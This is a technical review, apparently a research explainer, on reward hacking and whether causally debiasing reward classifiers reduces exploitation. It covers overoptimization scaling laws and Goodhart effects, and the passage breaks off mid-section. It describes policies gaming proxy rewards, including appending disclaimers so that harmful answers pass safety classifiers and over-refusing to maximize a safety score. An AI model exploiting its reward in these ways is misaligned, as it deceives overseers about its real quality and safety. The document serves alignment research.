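# Does causally debiasing a reward classifier reduce exploitation by the policy optimized against it?

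## Reward classifiers, spurious features and what counts as less exploitation

A reward classifier is a model that takes a prompt and an answer and scores how good or safe the answer is. Developers use the score to improve the policy, which is the language model that writes the answers. They may train the policy until its answers score higher, or let it write several answers and keep the one with the best score. The score is called the proxy reward because it stands in for the true reward, the actual quality or safety of the answers, which is impractical to measure across millions of them. A policy exploits the classifier when it gains proxy reward in ways that add no true reward. This is also called reward hacking.

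Much of this exploitation relies on spurious features, which are properties of an answer that correlate with the labels in the classifier's training data but do not themselves make the answer better or safer. Length is the best-known example, and others are flattery and apologetic phrasing. Causal debiasing methods modify the classifier so that altering such a feature alone no longer changes the score. This does not guarantee that the policy will exploit the classifier less, because the policy also responds to everything else that affects the score.

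### From labels to a score

Most reward classifiers are built from language models. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual construction, in which a pretrained backbone turns the prompt $x$ and the answer $y$ into a vector, and a small layer, typically linear, maps that vector to a single number $r(x,y)$. Two kinds of training label are common, and each has its own loss.

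With preference labels, annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The Bradley-Terry model turns scores into a probability for that choice. If $y_w$ is the answer they preferred and $y_l$ the one they rejected, then

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{\exp r(x,y_w)}{\exp r(x,y_w)+\exp r(x,y_l)} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of this probability over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$:

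$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

People usually reserve the term "reward model" for a classifier of this kind. With safety labels, annotators mark single answers as safe ($\ell=1$) or unsafe ($\ell=0$), and training minimizes the cross-entropy

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,\ell)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\ell\log\sigma(r(x,y)) + (1-\ell)\log(1-\sigma(r(x,y)))\big].$$

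Neither loss accounts for why an answer got its label, so using any feature that helps predict the label lowers the loss, whether or not the annotators based their judgments on it. More data of the same kind doesn't fix this. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that many different reward functions explain the same comparisons equally well at any sample size, so the data may not distinguish a spurious feature from a relevant one.

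### A classifier that likes disclaimers

Suppose a safety classifier is trained on data in which most safe answers are refusals, and most refusals include an apology or a warning. The classifier can then label many answers correctly by detecting these phrases. A policy optimized against it can raise a harmful answer's score by adding a disclaimer, without changing the harmful content.

Stock phrases correlate with the labels in real data too. In *Soft-Label Integration for Robust Toxicity Classification*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied model responses collected by a security company and found "I cannot" in 82% of the non-toxic ones and "I'm sorry" in 81%. One toxic response explains that networks such as Tor give access to the Dark Web, then adds "I must remind you that" and a warning about crime. A machine learning model classified it as non-toxic, which the researchers attributed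 to that phrase. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) ran an automated search for surface patterns in RewardBench2, a benchmark of preferred and rejected answers. In its safety subset, the odds that an answer was the preferred one were 161 times as high if it contained an apologetic refusal as if it did not.

A correlation in the data, even one that large, does not establish that a trained classifier uses the pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava did not test any reward models on RewardBench2. In their experiments on a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, a word pattern with an odds ratio of about 10 in the training data had no reliable effect on either of the two models they trained.

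To find out whether an apology affects a judge's verdict, one has to change the apology and see whether the verdict changes. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested eleven general-purpose language models as safety judges by pairing each answer with a copy that differed only in opening with an apology, and asking which was safer. The correct verdict is always a tie. GPT-4 Turbo favoured the apologetic copy by a net 97 percentage points, GPT-4o by 83 and Claude 3 Haiku by 67, while Command R Plus was nearly indifferent and Command R favoured the original by 49. The effect was smaller in a more realistic test, where the two answers came from different models and only one carried the apology, which changed the win rate by at most 15 points. These judges are prompted models from 2023 and 2024 rather than trained reward classifiers, so the effect sizes may not carry over.

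### How the policy finds the disclaimer

Best-of-n is the simpler way to optimize against a classifier. The policy, with its weights unchanged, samples $n$ answers to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest score:

$$y^{*} = \arg\max_{y\in\{y_1,\dots,y_n\}} r(x,y), \qquad y_1,\dots,y_n \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x).$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting policy. Even this mild procedure can make a rare feature common. If the starting policy adds a disclaimer to one answer in ten, independently across samples, then 81% of batches of sixteen contain at least one disclaimer, and a classifier that rewards disclaimers strongly enough will select an answer with a disclaimer from every such batch.

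Reinforcement learning changes the weights. The usual objective rewards a high score and charges for distance from the starting policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The first term is the average score of the answers that $\pi$ writes to the training prompts. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, averaged over the same prompts, measures how far the new distribution over answers has moved from the old one, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. This objective has a known optimum,

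$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

so every answer gains or loses probability exponentially in its score. A toy calculation gives a feel for what that does to a disclaimer. Let the score be a content term plus a bonus of 1 for a disclaimer, and let the starting policy add disclaimers to 10% of its answers regardless of content. The optimum multiplies the odds of a disclaimer by $e^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta=0.5$ the share of answers with disclaimers goes from 10% to 45%, and at $\beta=0.2$ to 94%. The bonus does nothing at all to the content.

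In practice, policies drift toward cautious language when developers optimize heavily for a safety reward. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2022) reported that over-trained policies could add boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to hostile prompts. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) describes a policy that, after too much training, often opened with "I am not designed to ...". *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) lists a refusal to give advice on self-harm as an example of reward hacking, with the comment "Overly cautious responses".

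Unlike a disclaimer added to unchanged content, a refusal really is safe, though it is unhelpful. In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), a policy trained only on a safety classifier's score became almost perfectly safe by refusing an extremely large share of requests. A reward that also penalized excessive refusal avoided this and still raised the safety rate from about 60% to over 97% on a separate classifier. The refusing policy exploited its classifier if the true reward includes usefulness, but if the true reward is safety alone, the policy did what its developers asked.

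### The causal graph

The disclaimer problem can be described with a causal graph that splits each answer in the training data into its content (what it tells the reader) and its wording (here, whether it contains an apology or disclaimer). Content causes the label, because annotators read what the answer reveals and mark it safe or unsafe. Ideally, wording does not affect the label, but it still correlates with the label because both depend on whether the model that wrote the answer refused. When it refused, it both withheld the dangerous content and apologized.

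In the graph that Yang and colleagues draw for ordinary reward modelling, both causal and non-causal factors influence the classifier's predicted reward. The arrow from wording to predicted reward is the one a policy can exploit, and causal debiasing tries to remove it.

In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) separate the true reward from the human label and allow the spurious factor to affect the label directly, since annotators have biases too. When it does, a classifier that predicts the labels perfectly has also learned the annotators' bias. Bai, Kaplan and colleagues suspected this had happened in their own data. Their earlier instructions had told workers simply to choose the more harmless answer, which probably produced many labels in favour of evasive answers and so a preference model that rewarded evasiveness.

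What counts as spurious depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) defines a correlation as spurious when it links the target to a feature that is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. If the task were to detect refusals, an apology would be fair evidence. The paper also separates correlations that exist in the world from those created by a skewed sample. The link between apology and safety exists at least partly in the world, since models that refuse do tend to apologize, and a more representative sample of answers would still contain it.

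An intervention sets one feature to a chosen value and leaves everything else about the answer as it was. Putting an apology in front of a finished answer is an intervention on wording. Comparing the average score of apologetic answers with that of the rest is not, because the apologetic ones are also mostly refusals, and they would score higher even under a classifier that was blind to apologies. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, define a reward model's sensitivity to an attribute by the intervention instead:

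$$\mathrm{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y(1)) - r(x,y(0))\big],$$

where $y(1)$ and $y(0)$ are the same answer with and without the attribute. In practice they ask a language model to rewrite the answer, and the rewriter also fixes typos and tidies the formatting along the way. Their remedy is to rewrite twice and compare the rewrite with the rewrite of the rewrite, so that both sides carry the same accidental edits. This gives an unbiased estimate if those edits do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and if their effect on the reward simply adds to the rest.

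Counterfactual invariance is the ideal that debiasing aims for. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, defined it for predictors in general, and Wang and colleagues carried it over to reward models. A score $r$ is counterfactually invariant to a feature $Z$ if

$$r(T(z)) = r(T(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z',$$

where $T(z)$ is the prompt and answer as they would have been had $Z$ taken the value $z$. This asks for more than an average effect of zero. A classifier that added a point for disclaimers on medical questions and took one off on legal questions could have an average effect of zero and still be wide open to a policy that had noticed the difference.

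### Features that are only partly spurious

The definition works best for features that have no bearing on quality, and few features are like that. An answer may be longer because it includes a step that others leave out, or because it makes the same point twice. Lamparth and colleagues treat length as the standard case of a partly informative feature, because it contributes to true reward through comprehensiveness but is also associated with hedging and sycophancy. Veitch and colleagues give a similar case in which they want to predict how helpful a product review is while ignoring its sentiment. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review, and the detail helps readers, so part of the link between sentiment and helpfulness is real.

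Experimenters can sometimes separate the effect of length from the effect of quality. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had a model rephrase answers at greater length while keeping the meaning constant, and found that this changed their judges' win rates by less than 2.5 points. Earlier studies had reported a strong preference for longer answers, but those answers could also have been better.

Disclaimers can likewise be empty or useful. "I must remind you that this can be risky" adds nothing to instructions for a crime, but "Never mix this with bleach" is the most important sentence in an answer about cleaning products, even though a pattern matcher may treat it as a disclaimer. A classifier forced to ignore both loses information about safety. This is overcorrection, in which the correction removes something useful or reverses the bias, and true reward falls.

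### Three claims about a debiased classifier

The claim that debiasing made a safety classifier harder to exploit may mean any of three things, each of which needs different evidence: the classifier's score reacts less to disclaimers, the optimized policy writes fewer disclaimers, or the policy's answers are safer.

Measuring how sensitive the score is to the disclaimer requires a fixed set of answers but no policy. The evaluator scores each answer with and without the disclaimer and records the difference.

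The only way to learn how often the policy writes disclaimers is to optimize against the classifier, with best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and count them. An invariant score does not guarantee a low count. If the starting policy apologizes whenever it refuses, and the classifier correctly scores refusals of dangerous instructions higher, apologies will become more common even though they don't raise the score. A low count may also just reflect a change in the scale of the scores. In the optimum above, only the ratio $r/\beta$ matters, so halving every score has the same effect as doubling $\beta$. Debiasing usually changes the scale, as Lamparth and colleagues note. If a method shrinks the scores, the policy moves less from its starting point and shows less of every behavior that optimization increases, including disclaimers.

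That is why the claim about true reward has to include the words "at the same optimization pressure". Optimization pressure is how far the procedure has pushed the policy toward high proxy reward, usually measured as KL divergence from the starting policy, or by $n$ for best-of-n. In the toy calculation at $\beta=0.2$, disclaimers alone account for about 2 nats of KL divergence (nats are units based on natural logarithms). If the bonus for disclaimers is removed and the total divergence stays the same, those 2 nats can go toward better content. This is the best case for causal debiasing, and it assumes that the classifier rewards nothing else besides content. If the score has a second spurious feature, some or all of the freed divergence may go toward that feature instead, which is called bias substitution. Lamparth and colleagues report a training run in which the policy showed less of the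 targeted feature but got worse: a length penalty cut the average answer from 204 tokens to 170, while accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41.

So only the claim about true reward fully answers the question. Testing it also takes the most resources, because it requires an optimized policy and a trustworthy measure of quality other than the classifier. A single comparison may not be enough, because true reward tends to rise and then fall as optimization continues. A debiased classifier that leads to higher true reward than one without debiasing under light optimization could lead to the same or lower true reward under heavy optimization.

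## How true reward changes as optimization pressure grows

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how true reward rises and then falls as optimization pressure grows, and fitted the curve with short formulas that later work still uses. The formulas help in judging debiasing methods because they separate two ways a better classifier could help, by increasing the true reward gained per nat of optimization or by delaying the decline.

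### A gold model in place of people

Measuring true reward with human judges would be very expensive, because every point on the curve needs new judgments of new answers. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model of 6 billion parameters, already trained on human preferences, and treated its score as the true reward. This score is called the gold reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the answer it scored higher. The researchers held out a tenth of the pairs and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and recorded the proxy and gold scores as optimization proceeded.

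One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a proxy of 12 million parameters, the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a muddled sentence about tornadoes, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about potholes and had a gold score of 0.55, slightly above the sponge. Scores on single prompts are this erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

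The design does not measure any gap between the gold model and what people want, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. This gap matters especially for debiasing because a gold model trained on human preferences may also reward length or apologies. In that case, a proxy that stops rewarding them agrees less with the gold model, and the experiment shows a loss even if readers would have preferred the new answers.

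### Two fitted curves

Let $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$ be the square root of the divergence from the starting policy, and let $R$ be the gain in gold reward over that policy. Gao and colleagues found

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted separately for each optimization method. This $\beta$ is different from the KL penalty coefficient in the reinforcement learning objective, which is also written $\beta$. In the best-of-n formula, $\alpha$ is the initial rate of gain per unit of $d$, and $\beta$ sets how quickly that rate falls as $d$ grows. The reinforcement learning formula cannot hold very close to the starting policy, because its slope goes to infinity as $d$ approaches zero.

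The researchers found both forms by trying out curves, not from theory. But they chose the best-of-n form using only data up to $n=1{,}000$, about 6 nats, and its prediction held when they later ran the experiment to $n=60{,}000$, about 10 nats.

Larger proxies did better, and the coefficients changed smoothly with size. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ fitted every proxy, and all of the improvement came from a lower $\beta$. More training data also helped, although the coefficients changed less regularly, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Policy size made surprisingly little difference. Policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL divergence, though two sizes are limited evidence.

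Developers often use a KL penalty to limit exploitation. In these experiments, the penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold reward. It had the same effect on gold reward as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. If it holds, adjusting the penalty changes where the policy ends up on the curve of gold reward against divergence, but improving the curve itself requires a better classifier.

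True reward still rises and then falls with newer models. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using smaller language models as judges and a 32-billion-parameter judge as the gold standard. One policy learned from a judge that had specialized training and reasoned before giving a verdict. Another learned from the same judge without the specialized training. The first policy's gold Elo rating was higher than the second's when it peaked at 803, but by training step 460 it had fallen to 501, below the second policy's 542.

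### Where the peak lies

For best-of-n, setting the derivative $\alpha-2\beta d$ to zero puts the peak at

$$d^{*}=\frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R(d^{*})=\frac{\alpha^{2}}{4\beta}.$$

If $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, true reward peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta=2$, or 4 nats, with a gain of 1. (One figure caption in Gao and colleagues' paper gives $\alpha/2\beta as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) If debiasing halves $\beta$ to 0.125, the peak moves to $d=4$, or 16 nats, and the gain doubles to 2. True reward still declines after the peak. Under the formula, it returns to its starting value at 64 nats, compared with 16 nats without debiasing. Only $\beta=0$ would eliminate the decline, and $\beta$ is unlikely to be zero if the classifier has any exploitable error left.

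The reinforcement learning curve is even more sensitive. Its peak is at $d^{*}=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, with height $\beta d^{*}$. With $\alpha=1$, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from about 7 nats to about 20 and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79. A modest improvement in a classifier could therefore allow a much longer training run. For the same reason, estimating $\beta$ slightly wrong makes the predicted stopping point very inaccurate.

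### How far best-of-n pushes the policy

Sixteen nats is far beyond what best-of-n applies in practice. To see why, rank all the answers the starting policy might give by their proxy score, and let $u$ be the share of them that a given answer beats. For a random answer $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ it has density $nu^{n-1}$, so the divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\!\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

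Best-of-64 sampling has a KL divergence of about 3.2 nats from the base policy. Each doubling of the number of samples adds roughly 0.7 nats, so reaching 16 nats would take about 24 million samples per prompt.

The derivation assumes that no two sampled answers coincide. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is in general only an upper bound. It is nearly exact when each possible answer is very improbable, as with long free-form text. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, where the divergence cannot exceed $\log 2$, about 0.7 nats, however large $n$ becomes. Safety data can produce a similar case. If a policy gives the same short refusal, word for word, 20% of the time, and the classifier ranks that refusal first, the divergence cannot exceed $\log 5$, about 1.6 nats, and the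 formula gives about twice the true figure at $n=64$.

KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing optimization pressure between best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence to reach the same gold reward, and also more to overoptimize. A policy can change in ways that increase KL divergence without affecting either the proxy or the gold reward. Comparisons at "the same optimization pressure" are therefore safe only within one method.

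The table applies the best-of-n formula to the example classifier and to two hypothetical corrections, one that halves $\beta$ and one that raises $\alpha$ by a fifth.

| Classifier | Gain at best-of-64 | Gain at 16 nats | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ($\alpha=1$, $\beta=0.25$) | 0.99 | 0.00 | 1.00 at 4 nats |
| $\beta$ halved | 1.38 | 2.00 | 2.00 at 16 nats |
| $\alpha$ raised to 1.2 | 1.34 | 0.80 | 1.44 at 5.8 nats |

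At best-of-64, the two corrections look almost the same, and true reward under the original classifier hasn't started to decline. An evaluation that stops there can show that a debiased classifier is better under light optimization pressure, but it provides little evidence about training that goes much further.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) lists four shapes for true reward under best-of-n: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, a fall and then a rise, and immediate decline. It also states a theorem that true reward has at most one turning point as $n$ grows. The theorem is too strong, because it puts no condition on how true reward varies along the proxy's ranking. Suppose answers are good (true reward 1) if the proxy ranks them between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and bad (true reward 0) otherwise.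 Average true reward then rises from 0.40 at $n=1$ to 0.61 at $n=3$, falls to 0.05 at $n=50$, and rises again to 0.99 at $n=5{,}000$. The conclusion holds if true reward changes direction at most once along the ranking, but the riddle about the sponge suggests that individual prompts can violate this condition.

Averages over prompts can also hide a decline. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, had a robot policy propose up to 75 candidate movements at a time and chose among them using a physics simulator with known errors built in. Over all 60 tasks, going from 1 candidate to 75 raised the share of episodes completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0%, against 49.8% with an accurate simulator. But in one group of tasks near simulated human hands, safe completion fell from 82% to 70% between 30 and 75 candidates. The researchers picked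 out that group because it showed the effect, and the result rests on 50 episodes per setting, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The rise in unsafe choices was more systematic. Even under a rule that never picks a movement with a predicted violation, their number rose from 95 to 161 as the candidates went from 5 to 75. The simulator had wrongly passed all of these movements as safe, and a policy gets harmful answers past a safety classifier in the same way.

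### Which errors bring true reward down

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, divide it into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial effects. Causal debiasing can't address all four.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If the proxy score is true reward plus independent noise, then the highest-scoring answers tend to be both better and luckier than average. When both parts are normally distributed with variances $\sigma_V^2$ and $\sigma_X^2$, a proxy gain of one point brings on average

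$$\frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_X^2}$$

points of true reward, which is half a point if the variances are equal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this as the easiest form to beat, by Bayesian reasoning, while Manheim and Garrabrant call it unavoidable. Both can be right. One can discount every score for the expected luck and so forecast true reward correctly, but if all answers are equally noisy, the discount doesn't change which answer wins. In any case true reward keeps rising under this kind of error, only more slowly than the proxy. Gao and colleagues concluded that something else must cause the decline they saw.

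They mainly suspected extremal Goodhart, in which optimization leads the policy to produce answers unlike any in the classifier's training data. For example, longer answers may really be better throughout the training data, but the policy may learn to write answers several times longer than any found there. *Embedded Agency* likens extremal Goodhart to extrapolation and regressional Goodhart to interpolation, and notes that the extremal form is harder to anticipate because behavior changes suddenly.

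Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on a correlation as though it were a cause. For example, informativeness may make answers both longer and better, in which case lengthening an answer does not make it more informative. Adding a disclaimer to a harmful answer is another example. Causal debiasing is designed to target errors of this kind.

In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with its own goals responds to the metric. One of Manheim and Garrabrant's variants is the "cobra effect", named after the story of people who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. In this variant, the agent manipulates a cause of the metric that the regulator had ignored. A policy that discovers that disclaimers raise its reward does something similar without intending to. Gao and colleagues reserve the term "adversarial Goodhart" for policies that actively manipulate the proxy. They thought their own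 models were too weak to do this, and warned that their scaling laws might break down for stronger ones.

They also tentatively linked the error categories to the coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Regressional error would lower $\alpha$, extremal error would account for most of $\beta$, and causal error would look much like regressional error. On that reading, removing a purely causal error makes optimization more productive, but true reward still eventually declines. Removing a feature that loses its value at extremes, such as length, would also lower $\beta$.

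Debiasing can therefore remove only the spurious features its designers can identify, along with any extremal errors those features would have caused. It does not remove random label noise or unidentified out-of-distribution failures, and the policy may find these as optimization continues.

### One correction in a classifier with two flaws

As a simple example, let $c$ be the quality of an answer's content, and let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be two spurious features, such as length and cautious wording. Across the starting policy's answers, all three are independent standard normal variables. The classifier's score is $c+s_1+s_2$. True reward is $c-\tfrac14 s_1^2-\tfrac14 s_2^2$, so small deviations from the average length or wording barely reduce it, but large ones do harm.

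The KL-regularized optimum moves the averages of all three features by the same amount, because the classifier weights them equally. At $K$ nats each average moves by $\sqrt{2K/3}$. With $d=\sqrt K$, true reward changes by

$$R(d)=\sqrt{\tfrac23}\,d-\tfrac13 d^2,$$

which has exactly the form that Gao and colleagues fitted for best-of-n. The peak is at 1.5 nats, with a gain of 0.5. Now remove $s_1$ from the score. The remaining two averages each move by $\sqrt K$, and

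$$R(d)=d-\tfrac14 d^2.$$

True reward now peaks at 4 nats, and the gain at the peak doubles to 1. The correction raises $\alpha$ and lowers $\beta$, so true reward improves even though some exploitation moves to the other feature, $s_2$, which the policy shifts by 22% more than before at the same divergence.

The outcome changes if $s_1$ was harmless, so that true reward is $c-\tfrac14 s_2^2$. The original classifier then gives $\sqrt{2/3}\,d-\tfrac16 d^2$, and the debiased one still gives $d-\tfrac14 d^2$. Debiasing raises both $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so it helps up to about 4.8 nats and hurts beyond that. At 16 nats the original classifier still yields a gain of 0.60, while the debiased one yields no gain. This happens because some of the optimization pressure had gone into the harmless feature, and debiasing redirects part of it to the harmful feature $s_2$.

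Real features are neither independent nor normally distributed, and the reductions in true reward used here are invented. Still, the model shows why neither outcome should be surprising. Telling them apart would require measuring $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for an ordinary classifier and for a debiased one trained on the same labels. No study appears to have published that comparison. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) comes closest. It fitted the reinforcement learning formula to win rates and separately plotted win rate against KL divergence with and without a length penalty.

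### Errors with heavy tails

So far the errors have been well behaved, in that very large ones are very rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked what happens when they are not. They write the proxy reward as $U=V+X$, with $V$ the true reward and $X$ the error, and call $X$ heavy-tailed if the probability of an error above $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

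$$\lim_{x\to\infty}e^{tx}\Pr(X>x)=\infty\quad\text{for all } t>0.$$

When the proxy reward's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy, while its true reward is no better than the starting policy's. It does this by very occasionally producing an answer with an extreme error. Suppose errors above $x$ have probability $x^{-3}$ under the starting policy, so that errors above 100 occur one time in a million. A policy that produces them one time in a hundred adds at least 1 to its average proxy reward, at a KL divergence of about 0.08 nats. Producing errors above 10,000 one time in ten thousand adds as much at about 0.002 nats. If the errors are normally distributed with unit variance, raising the average error by 1 requires a KL divergence of at least half a nat.

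*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches a related conclusion without a KL penalty. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, proxy and goal are negatively correlated among the top proxy scores. Normally distributed errors produce only a very weak Goodhart effect.

Kwa and colleagues also proved that if error and true reward are independent and light-tailed, and true reward has no upper limit, then loosening the KL penalty lets true reward grow without bound. They examined two open reward models to find out whether errors are light-tailed or heavy-tailed in practice. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts by a chat model, with no sign of a heavy tail. A search for token sequences with extreme scores found only modest scores, and the sequences were so improbable that using one of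 them 1% of the time would add over 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. A stronger search might have found more extreme scores, and light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

Light tails and independence together would rule out the decline that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues think the independence assumption fails. In their example, true reward has a standard normal distribution, and the proxy's errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Answers whose true reward is within one standard deviation of the average get noisy scores, with an error variance of 4, and all others get exact ones. The very highest scores then go almost entirely to mediocre answers with large positive errors, so true reward falls back to the average under strong selection.

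Causal debiasing addresses one source of dependence between error and quality, a named feature that earns a high score and makes answers worse. It would remove a heavy tail only if that feature caused it. For a safety classifier, a simpler remedy is to use the probability that an answer is safe as the reward. Unlike the raw score behind it, this probability lies between 0 and 1, and Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case. Bounding the reward does not help with mediocre answers that score well by chance.

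### How much a fixed set of labels allows

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how overoptimization depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a budget of $K$ nats, the best achievable gain in gold reward is of order

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)}.$$

They derive it from a simplified model in which every possible answer has its own gold reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of the answers admissible. The policy learns about the rewards only through the $M$ comparisons, and whoever chose the pairs knew neither the rewards nor the future prompts. The gain then cannot exceed

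$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The proof gives two upper bounds on the gain, one from divergence and one from data. For the first, a policy that picks answers independently of their rewards gains nothing on average, and a general inequality shows that a change of $K$ nats can raise the average of a normal variable by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. For the second, $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ are admissible for a given prompt. The comparisons give no information about the other answers, so their expected reward is average. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of those $2pM$, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws grows like the square root of the logarithm of their number.

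To show that a policy can come close to this limit, Aouad and colleagues use the $M$ comparisons to rank about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers, testing every pair, and choose from the top of the ranking. For large budgets, the two bounds differ by a factor of at most about $\sqrt2$. The formula implies steeply diminishing returns. With $p=1$, doubling the data from 90,000 to 180,000 comparisons raises the limit by less than 3%.

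A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold labels, and the researchers trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on $M$ comparisons, with $M$ between 600 and 300,000. They ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 answers on each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward for each proxy. Across ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and optimization method, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 95% to 99% of the variance in that peak, while $\sqrt M$ explained about 80% at best. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ did about as well as $\sqrt{\log M}$, so the evidence for logarithmic growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact form. The fits describe only how the peak changes with the amount of data, because the researchers picked the best $n$ for each proxy.

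In the model, debiasing cannot raise the ceiling, because it reuses the same $M$ comparisons and the upper bound covers every policy that learns from those labels, however its developers fit the classifier. But a real classifier may fall well short of that ceiling. An ideal classifier in the model would score each answer by its expected gold reward given the labels, and a larger divergence budget would never lower the expected gold reward of the policy optimized against it. If expected gold reward does fall as the budget grows, it is a sign that the classifier uses its labels poorly, which debiasing might fix.

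The inference fails outside the model because the model assumes that rewards are independent, so that a label on one answer carries no information about any other. Taken literally, the model predicts no gain in Aouad and colleagues' own experiment, where the test prompts and their answers were all new. The proxies produced gains because they had learned features that carry over from one answer to another, which the model represents only crudely, through the fraction $p$. Debiasing changes those features. In the example with $c$, $s_1$ and $s_2$, removing one spurious feature doubled the peak gain without any new labels. Debiasing also adds information that the comparisons lack, such as a developer's judgment that length should not count, or pairs of answers that differ only in their wording.

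The part of the bound that comes from divergence still holds, because it does not require independent rewards. It requires only that the gold scores of the starting policy's answers have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. Under that condition, best-of-64 sampling, which has a divergence of 3.2 nats, cannot raise gold reward by more than about 2.5 standard deviations, however good the classifier is.

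## Training the classifier to ignore a spurious feature

Developers can change the training loss so that the classifier learns to ignore spurious features. Some methods penalize the classifier when its score depends on a feature that the developer names. Others try to filter out irrelevant information without requiring the developer to name a feature. Researchers have trained policies against both kinds of classifier, and the results range from clear gains in true reward to a collapse.

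### Independence in place of invariance

The most direct way to teach counterfactual invariance would be to show the classifier pairs of answers that differ only in the spurious feature. Wang and colleagues consider such pairs too hard to obtain for a feature like length, because it is unclear what a given answer of length 100 would have been at length 50. They instead aim for the score to be statistically independent of the feature, a weaker condition that needs only ordinary data. For length, this means long and short answers should have the same distribution of scores.

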